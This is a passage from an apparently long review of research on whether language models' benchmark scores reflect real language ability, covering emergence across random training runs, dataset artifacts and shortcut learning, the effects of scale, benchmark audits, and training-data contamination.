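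As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successes outnumbered failures. Training only one model at each size can be even more misleading. If 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which would look like an emergent ability. The developer also has an 8% chance of seeing the opposite, which would look as if scaling had destroyed the ability.

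Zhao and colleagues found the clusters in the loss as well, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. The clusters did not appear at the smallest sizes, where every network failed. This suggests that a network needs a minimum capacity to learn the task, but that this minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

Running such an experiment on large models would cost too much, so the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on news mixed with practice questions for MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% practice questions, the scores of the model with half a billion parameters again fell into two clusters. One was near zero, because those runs did not give valid answers to multiple-choice questions. The other was at or above about 25%, the score expected from guessing.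 The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored in the higher range. This supports the idea that answering in the right format is a separate skill, which larger models learn more reliably.

Random variation also makes the evidence against emergence harder to interpret. Sun and Wang analyzed two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of 12 tests, according to Berti and colleagues. But if models acquire an ability at different sizes, an average over thousands of them will be smooth even if each one improves abruptly.

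### What changes inside the model

A sudden improvement would be more convincing if researchers could find what had changed in the network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) does this for Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. EleutherAI, which made Pythia, has released ten training runs of each size from different random starts, with copies of the model saved throughout training.

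They used four simple tasks. In one, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, which it had to supply. The others were to repeat the end of a word that had appeared earlier, to give the next number in a numbered list, and to work out that John was giving something to Mary, not himself.

During training, the probability of the right token was usually very low until it rose abruptly between one saved copy of the model and the next, making that token the most probable. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. On the copying task, all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did.

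The researchers then compared the copies saved just before and just after the jump. In the earlier copy, they replaced one attention head's pattern, meaning how much weight it gives to each earlier position, with the same head's pattern from the later copy. They changed nothing else and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased. After testing every head this way, they simultaneously replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the greatest effect. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy could already do much of the task once its heads attended to the right positions.

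Some of the new patterns were easy to interpret. On the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to find the token to copy. In the sentence about John and Mary, one head gave a lot of weight to "John" before the jump and most of its weight to "Mary" afterwards.

To find out why such patterns appear suddenly, Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks. In one, each answer depended on whether the sum of three particular bits, each 0 or 1, was odd or even. Knowing only two of the bits doesn't help, because the answer still depends on the third, so a network gets little reward for a partly correct pattern. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned almost immediately. Longer inputs made the pattern harder to find, while more attention heads made it easier, perhaps because each head searches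 separately. This may explain why larger language models acquire these abilities earlier.

The replacement experiment is strong evidence that attention patterns cause the jumps, but the researchers mostly studied one prompt at a time. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different points in training, though copying prompts shared some of the mechanism. In the 410-million-parameter model, the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23%, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random.

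Berti and colleagues favour a stricter definition of emergence, proposed by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, which requires a simple internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. The attention patterns are a good candidate for such a mechanism, but the tasks were elementary and the models had fewer than a billion parameters. Researchers have not yet looked for such mechanisms behind most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

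### A new method may not be a human one

Even a real, well-understood sudden jump in ability may have little to do with how people use language. The attention heads that solve the copying task have access to every earlier token, whereas a person who had read the numbers once would have to recall them from memory.

Zhao and colleagues also studied a case in which the human rule is clear. English speakers turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Moving the first auxiliary instead would give "Can the dog that swim will bark?" In simple sentences, both rules give the same result, and every question in the training data was consistent with both. The structure of other sentences in the data gave indirect evidence for one rule or the other.

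Researchers trained small networks from 80 random starts and tested them on sentences where the English rule and a rule that moves the first auxiliary give different results. A network that always follows the English rule scores 100%, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%. When 90% of the indirect evidence favoured the English rule, three-layer networks scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks were more systematic, but some had learned the wrong rule, and this still happened in some runs when all the indirect evidence favoured the English rule.

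An average could hide this change completely. If 70% of the six-layer networks had learned the English rule and the rest had learned the other one, their average score would have been 70%, about the same as the three-layer networks' average. A graph of average score against size would have been flat, even though each larger network applied one rule every time instead of mixing the two.

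## How can a model pass a language test without the ability it tests?

When training data fits two rules, a network may learn the wrong one, as some of the six-layer networks did with English questions. Language tests often create the same situation by accident, because their items contain artifacts that a model can use as shortcuts to the right answer. Unlike a memorised answer, a shortcut also works on new items that contain the same artifact.

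### Guessing the answer from half the question

Some of the clearest cases come from natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers showed paid online workers photo captions and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In the example included in the instructions, the premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", the entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral sentence was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

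Many workers used the same tricks. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that entailments often had "animal" where the premise had "dog", and that neutral sentences often added a cause or purpose. The words "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were signs of contradiction, "cat" probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Length was another clue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer.

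They then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without the premise, it should have done little better than guessing. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises come from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone calls, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

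*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a classifier that read only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses. But the classifier also did well on one dataset that researchers had generated automatically from existing annotations. It scored 86.6% without the premise, while the best published model, which read both sentences, had scored 80.6%.

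A dataset can contain a cue without every model depending on it. Gururangan and colleagues measured this dependence by separating the SNLI test items that their classifier got right from those it got wrong. The best of three leading models, all of which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The cues clearly helped, but a model that used only the classifier's cues would have got almost everything in the second group wrong. This model was therefore also using something else, which could have been the meaning of the two sentences or another shortcut.

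### One item and a word-overlap shortcut

Hypothesis-only classifiers cannot detect shortcuts that involve both the premise and the hypothesis. For example, a model could learn to answer "follows" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailments contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, probably because workers sometimes wrote an entailment by deleting words from the premise.

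*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates this with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The shortcut checks whether each word of the hypothesis is in the premise. It ignores word order, so it gives the same result whether the actor paid the judge or the judge paid the actor.

| Premise | Answer from word overlap | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | Follows | Follows |
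| The actor was paid by the judge. | Follows | Does not follow |

Training on MultiNLI encourages a model to learn this rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training items that supported it and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule is right for 89% of the items it applies to. Getting all 261 exceptions wrong would lower accuracy on the 392,702 training items by less than 0.07 percentage points.

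The HANS test has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the overlap rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts. One treats any unbroken string of words from the premise as implied by it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other treats any complete clause in the premise as implied, even one that follows "if".

Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the shortcuts gave the correct answer. When the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, the models mostly scored below 10%, although random guessing would have given 50%. The test was fairly hard for people too. Three linguists averaged 97%, but 95 online participants averaged only 76%. The online participants scored 75% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 77% on pairs where it doesn't, so the shortcuts probably weren't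 causing their errors.

BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet it did well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require finding the subject. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MultiNLI to use it for inference.

### An argument test that fell to chance

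A model can use cue words to score high on tests that seem to need reasoning. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the model has to choose the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

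*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced the test and argued that a model could not solve it by looking at which words occur. Two years later, BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao suspected that this score was too high for a model without the necessary knowledge of the world.

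When only one of the two assumptions contained "not", that assumption was right 61% of the time. Such items made up 64% of the dataset, so a model that chose the assumption with "not" in those items and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. BERT had evidently found other cues too, because the assumption with "not" was right only 52% of the time on the test items. When BERT was trained on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%.

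Niven and Kao then added a second version of every item, with the opposite claim and the other assumption as the right answer. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption is that other search engines redirect to it. Any rule based only on the assumptions now gets exactly one version of each item right. On the balanced items, BERT's average accuracy fell to 50% and its best run to 53%.

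This is stronger evidence than the 71%, because a model that can score well without the claim might still use the claim when given one. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That conclusion is fair for this task, but BERT had only 1,210 training items. A larger model, or the same model with better training data, might learn more.

### What the remedies can establish

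One remedy is to remove items that are too easy to predict. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the items, discards the items they predict most easily, and repeats the process. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) report in their survey, *Data and its (dis)contents*, that models trained on the remaining data generalised better to unfamiliar data.

Filtering can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that the answer is not "contradiction". They would also lose good items, such as those that depend on knowing that a dog is an animal, which is part of understanding English. Even if a particular set of classifiers no longer finds a cue after filtering, a stronger classifier may still find one.

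Making a test difficult does not solve this. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote items over three rounds to fool existing models. The paper reports that in the second round, RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but trained on more text, scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so the hypotheses still held some clues, and RoBERTa got almost nothing from the premises.

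Contrast sets are more targeted. To make one, a person slightly changes an existing item so that its right answer changes, much as the two premises about the actor and the judge differ only in word order. If a model gets both versions right, a cue found in both cannot explain its success. But cues that differ between the versions still could, and someone has to check every new answer. Paullada and colleagues warn that VQA-CP, a rearranged version of a test with questions about images, had misleading cues of its own.

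Researchers can also add counterexamples to the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to MultiNLI, most of the models did very well on HANS. The researchers then left some types of sentence out of the added data. When BERT's training included passive premises whose hypotheses did not follow, but none whose hypotheses did, BERT scored 0% on the missing type. It had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, the rule that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

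A different kind of training discounts known cues. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, first trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI, then used its confidence c to weight each item in training the main model:

weight ≈ 1 / c^1.5

An item on which the hypothesis-only classifier is 95% confident gets a weight of about 1.1, and one on which it is 40% confident gets about 4.0. The main model therefore learns mostly from items whose labels are hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. Its accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while its agreement with the classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

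That fall is hard to interpret because Mathew gives the classifier's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. A perfect model would agree with the classifier whenever the classifier was right, so if the lower figure is correct, 45% agreement is close to ideal. If the higher figure is correct, the agreement was already too low before the new training.

Such training is also limited because it requires knowing the cue in advance and doesn't fix the test. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, note that it can also lower accuracy on ordinary items and leave more bias in the model's internal representations.

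### What does scale do to shortcuts?

If more text helps through artifacts, as Dentella and colleagues claim, larger models should depend on artifacts at least as much as smaller ones do. Some of the best evidence suggests that they depend on them less. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied how the amount of training text affects whether a model prefers grammatical rules to superficial ones.

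They trained 12 versions of RoBERTa from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the published RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion. The experiment then had three parts:

1. They checked whether each model could learn a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the".
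2. They fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a specific task, with labels that fitted both features. "The cats who eat mice are purring" would be a yes, and "Cats who are eating mice purr" a no.
3. They tested it on sentences where the features disagree. "Cats who eat mice are purring" is a yes by the grammatical rule and a no by the surface rule.

They did this for 20 pairs of features. Even models trained on little text could learn most of the features, though two of the four grammatical ones required about 100 million words. The models needed far more text to prefer the grammatical features, and those trained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base showed a fairly consistent preference for grammar, and it still often chose the surface rule.

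Models trained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the fine-tuning data. Models trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those trained on a million words never switched completely.

This is direct evidence that training on more text can make a model less likely to use shortcuts. It is less clear how much of the final improvement came from the amount of text, because RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages, while the others were trained only on Wikipedia and books.

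*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar improvement on HANS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million.

| Model | Training text before fine-tuning | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
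| BERT, large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The bigger models improved much more on HANS than on MultiNLI. But Tu and colleagues also raised base BERT's HANS score from the 53.8% McCoy and colleagues had reported to 62.5%, mainly by fine-tuning for longer. This gain was nearly as large as the one they got from tripling the parameters.

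The improvement also depended on counterexamples in MultiNLI. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis but did not entail it. As they removed the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap, accuracy on HANS fell, and most of the models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower accuracy. The large RoBERTa did slightly better than the others, but it also needed counterexamples in its training data.

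Scale helped little with a harder shortcut. In a test called PAWS, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Base BERT scored 36.1% and large RoBERTa 39.5%, while a BERT with no training before fine-tuning scored 40.6%. The training data contained only 247 similar counterexamples, which Tu and colleagues suspect was too few for such complicated sentences. When they trained models directly on PAWS, the models needed almost 12,000 examples to reach about 90%, whereas on HANS they quickly reached 100%.

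So larger models may abandon a shortcut after fewer exceptions to it, but how many they need depends on how hard the right rule is to learn. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a review by Du, He and colleagues (2022), also reports that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa depend less on artifacts. All of these models learned the task by fine-tuning, whereas people usually give today's models instructions or a few examples in a prompt.

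Larger models can be misled more by shortcuts in the examples they are given. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four examples of how to label a text, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They added the same word or sentence to every example with one label, then added it to new texts that should get the other label. When they added the sentence "This is a shortcut", accuracy on film reviews fell by 21.8 percentage points for a model from Meta's OPT family with 1.3 billion parameters and by 33.7 points for one with 13 billion. The larger model had started out more accurate but ended up less accurate than the smaller one.

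Across four datasets and two kinds of cue, the largest OPT model lost the most in six of eight comparisons, but the losses did not increase steadily with size across the three smaller ones. On product reviews with the added sentence, the largest model lost the least. The smallest GPT-2 lost only about one point on film reviews with an added word, but its score was already near chance and could not fall much further.

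The larger models may not have been wrong, because the examples in the prompt fitted two patterns equally well. A model that is better at learning from examples will also be better at learning accidental patterns in them. The errors are harder to justify in another experiment, where putting the cue in just one of eight examples was enough to mislead the models.

After post-training on flawed data, scores do not consistently rise with model size either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task, 90% of the training data contained a misleading cue. Scores fell with size after training on good responses (33.8%, 33.4% and 31.4%) but rose with size after preference tuning (35.8%, 37.2% and 38.2%). For the two larger models, the choice of training method changed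 the score by more than the 2.4-point gap between the smallest and largest models.

### Audits of benchmarks in 2026

Researchers have known about these problems since 2018, but widely used benchmarks still have them. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) checked 14 benchmarks with a classifier that used six simple features of an answer, including length, negation and hedging. Without seeing the questions, the classifier separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy on the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

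Negation was the most useful feature. This is partly legitimate, because the right response to a misconception is often "No". But a model could choose negated answers without knowing which beliefs are false.

The worst case was HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. Given one random answer of each kind, the classifier would rank the true one higher about 97% of the time. A newer benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA, and those items have the same flaw. At the other extreme, the figure for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, was 51%, hardly better than chance.

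A stronger classifier can score much higher without the question, but its score is harder to interpret. According to Namjoo and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025 reached 83% on TruthfulQA from the answer choices alone. Some of that score could reflect knowledge, since a model may recognise a false statement without seeing the question. The six-feature classifier has no such knowledge, so its 68.9% is better evidence of a flaw in the test.

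Namjoo and colleagues removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the cues, keeping 476 of 790. This cut the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. AFLite left more of the cues in place when it kept the same number of pairs, but the comparison favours their method because that method targets the six features used to judge the result.

They also tested whether the cues could mislead models. Using the full TruthfulQA, they trained simple true-or-false classifiers on the internal representations of nine open models. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the style of true ones. Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50%. The one built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 26.7%, but training it on the cleaned pairs raised this to 45.0%.

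Size did not predict which models the cues would mislead. The classifier built on a Qwen model of about the same size as that Llama scored 58.8%, no better than the one built on a Qwen model half as large. These results concern small open models and classifiers trained on top of them, so they are weak evidence of how the largest commercial models answer when asked directly.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, found a similar problem in fact-checking tests. In these tests, a model reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Test makers can easily create insufficient-evidence items by replacing the evidence with a placeholder, but a model can then learn to recognise the placeholder instead of judging the evidence.

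DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, was trained on items that used placeholders in place of insufficient evidence. It recognised insufficient evidence perfectly when the test also used placeholders. But on 54 items checked by people, where the passages were about the claim but did not settle it, DeBERTa never chose "not enough information" and usually answered that the evidence supported the claim. Training on related but insufficient passages raised its success rate on these items to 69%.

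Before any fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen with 7 billion parameters, handled the difficult items well. After Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the placeholder items alone, it failed in the same way as DeBERTa in all five training runs, because the flawed dataset had taught it a shortcut. Fine-tuning on a mixture of easy and difficult items prevented most of the damage.

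## How much of the gain comes from having seen the test or something like it?

Unlike a shortcut, memorisation helps only with items that were in the training data or resemble items that were. But people use "memorisation" to mean several different things, and each needs its own test.

Suppose a test item requires a model to choose "is" or "are" in "The dog that chased the cats ___ tired". The model might repeat the sentence from a web page in its training text, which is verbatim recall. The training text might include the test itself with its answers, which is exact contamination and may or may not leave a trace in the model. The text might instead include a rewritten version, such as "The puppy that followed the kittens is sleepy", which is contamination by paraphrase. Or the model might have seen none of these and still choose "is" because it is the more common word, as BERT favoured common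 verb forms in the experiment by Wei, Garrette and colleagues. Deleting test items from the training text would not remove this last effect.

### Larger models recall more

When the training text is public, researchers can easily test verbatim recall by giving a model the opening of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2022 with open models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. With each tenfold increase in model size, the share of passages reproduced word for word rose by about 19 percentage points. Models also recalled more when a passage occurred more often in the training text and when the opening was longer. GPT-2, which was trained on different text, completed far fewer of the passages, so most of them were not simply easy to guess.

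Scaling increases how much training text a model can recall, as a sceptic would expect, but this shows only what the model can reproduce when given the right opening words. A model is much less likely to memorize a test item that appears once among trillions of tokens than a famous one copied onto hundreds of pages. It can also memorize an item without needing that memory to find the answer.

### Why matching strings misses paraphrases

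Developers usually look for contamination by searching for strings that appear in both a test and the training text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3's developers searched for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for shared runs of 50 characters. If every tenth word of a test item is changed, the copy shares at most nine words in a row with the original, so it passes the 13-word filter. The dog sentence has only eight words, so even an exact copy would pass. Searching for shorter runs doesn't solve the problem, because short strings such as "The man is asleep" turn up in any large collection of text.

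When the training text is secret, researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a test. They can hide a word in a test item and ask the model to restore it, or check whether the model gives surprisingly high probabilities to the item's least predictable tokens. Both methods can mislead. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tried the first on Qwen3.8-27B, which restored the exact word in 43–70% of items on tests made of sentence pairs, mostly by copying it from the other sentence. When the researchers hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the figure fell to 23–35%. For one of the two models they checked, the second method flagged Adversarial NLI as possibly seen in training, probably because that test takes many of its passages from Wikipedia.

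### Equivalents of test items in the training text

Finding paraphrases of test items requires comparing content. Spiesberger and colleagues compared test items with the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, and called the overlap they found soft contamination. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item. For example, one item in MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written program that did the same thing.

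The researchers converted all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its earlier training text, about 260 GB altogether, into vectors that represent content. For each test item, they took the closest 0.1% of the training examples and had another language model check up to 100 of them from each part of the data for matches. In a sample that people had labelled, this model rarely accepted a false match but missed some real ones, so the match counts are probably too low.

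Every MBPP item had at least one equivalent in the training text, and so did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The search also found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this.

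To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of the items in one half, then tested it on the original items from both halves. They also gave it a related test as a control. The first test, MuSR, consists of long story problems such as murder mysteries.

| Test | Before | After exact copies (trained half / other half) | After equivalents (trained half / other half) | Related test, before and after equivalents |
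|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |

The table gives the best-scoring type of equivalent for each test. Only the exact copies of MBPP produced the pattern expected from rote memory, a large gain on the trained half and almost none on the other. On MuSR, scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model had learned something about that kind of problem. Training on texts that were similar in topic but not equivalent barely helped.

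Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new items from the same test but not to related tests. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related tests is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related test for MuSR, where guessing would score about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. On MBPP, training on equivalents raised the score on the related test by nearly 12 points, which looks like a real gain in programming ability. The training answers also included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher model produced larger gains. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a good solver, much like the practice effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured.

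A further experiment used a more realistic dose. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were true equivalents, which suggests a rate of

0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004

or 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. The researchers took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the *other* 125 items than a copy trained without the equivalents. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. Part of Olmo 3's lead arose because the clean copy got worse during training, from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

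Ten points is a large gain, but it estimates how much exposure to similar problems could raise MuSR scores, not how much it has raised them. The rate of equivalent problems came from short programming tasks, which are very common online, while the search found no natural equivalents of MuSR problems. Although each item had a realistic number of equivalents in the data, MuSR problems together made up 5% of it.

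The definition also works poorly for grammar. Any sentence with a singular subject and a plural noun in a relative clause would count as equivalent to the dog sentence, because the rule learned from one is enough to handle the other. Children learn from such sentences too. A model that has generalised from them has learned agreement, and "contamination" is a fair complaint only if the test was meant to measure something broader.

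### Shortcuts or memorisation?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis revisited a puzzling result about natural language inference that Talman and other colleagues reported in 2021. Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI kept much of their accuracy after the researchers removed all the nouns. Without nouns, "The judge was paid by the actor" becomes "The was paid by the", and "The actor paid the judge" becomes "The paid the". A person could only guess whether one follows from the other. A model that still answers correctly may recognise the item from training, or it may be using a cue that remains in the text.

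The new study tested eight large language models and several older fine-tuned ones. Its main measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (score on damaged items − chance) / (score on intact items − chance)

A model that falls from 90% to 70% on a test with three labels retains 65% of its above-chance accuracy. When nouns were removed from the test items, every system that answered directly retained 36–72% on MultiNLI but 14–29% on Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to fool existing models. Size made little difference. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 retained 68% and 70% on MultiNLI, and 14% and 19% on Adversarial NLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, by contrast retained similar amounts on both, though the researchers gave it only 400 items from each task.

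MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so memorization seemed a plausible explanation. The researchers tested this by searching the public training text of Olmo 2, the previous version of the model, for runs of 13 words from each item. They found the premise for 21% of MultiNLI items and for over 70% of items in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI. Yet models coped worse with missing nouns on Adversarial NLI, even though more of its source text was in the training data. Within each test, performance fell about as much on items whose premise was in the training text as on the others. Seven of 80 such comparisons showed a reliable difference, not all in the same direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

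This search could find only verbatim text, the weakness that Spiesberger and colleagues exposed. Better evidence comes from 368 new items, most with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote hypotheses for the premises, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed.

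| Words left in the item | Share retained, MultiNLI style | Share retained, without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

No model could have memorised these items, yet all eight retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style ones when only the nouns were missing. Keeping only nouns and verbs deletes "not", "never" and other small words that carry the cues, and this reversed the advantage in all seven models tested on that version. We would expect this reversal if the models were using shortcuts, and memory of particular items does not explain it.

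Memory may still have helped indirectly. A model could learn from MultiNLI, or from rewritten copies of it, that negation signals contradiction in this kind of test. The model could therefore pick up a shortcut through soft contamination, and testing it on new items in the same style would not reveal where it learned the shortcut.

The models got 93–98% of the cue-free items right when the items' words were intact. So they could draw these inferences without the usual cues, although the items were easy and most had been labelled by one volunteer. Background knowledge can also help models answer correctly when the input is damaged. On biomedical yes-or-no questions, models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance after the researchers removed the passages containing the evidence. The questions alone gave a simple classifier no useful cue, so the models probably already knew the answers.

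### Probable and improbable answers

Frequency can affect a model's answer even when its training data didn't include the item or anything equivalent. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a network trained to predict text should do better when the task is common, the input is probable and the right answer is probable text. They found these effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

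The rule for decoding is the same in both cases, so probability should not matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the effect to next-token training by way of Bayes' rule. Applied to the cipher, the rule is:

p(answer | coded message) ∝ p(coded message | answer) × p(answer)

A perfect decoder rules out every wrong answer, so it makes no difference how common each answer is in ordinary text. If decoding is imperfect, a wrong answer can still win by being more common. Suppose the coded letters favour the right answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong one is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The model will then rate the wrong answer five times as likely as the right one. On this account, better decoding should shrink the effect without removing it, at least until decoding is perfect.

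The results for reasoning models fit this. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 in a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

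"Must" expresses an obligation in "You must leave" and a conclusion in "It must be raining", and one sense may be much more common in a model's training text. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) found that next-token models trained on general text handled the more common senses of "may" and "must" better, but only where the context gave little help. Models that fill in hidden words showed less of this effect. Models trained on the kind and amount of language a child might hear had no consistent preference, though they may not have seen enough examples to develop one. Defaulting to the more common sense when the context is unclear seems a reasonable way to read an ambiguous word.

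### Language puzzles in disguise

Linguistics olympiads can test language ability with little help from memory. Contestants get a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, work out the rules, and translate new sentences. Models may already know something of the language, so *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) disguised 82 problems from the UK olympiad by changing the spelling.

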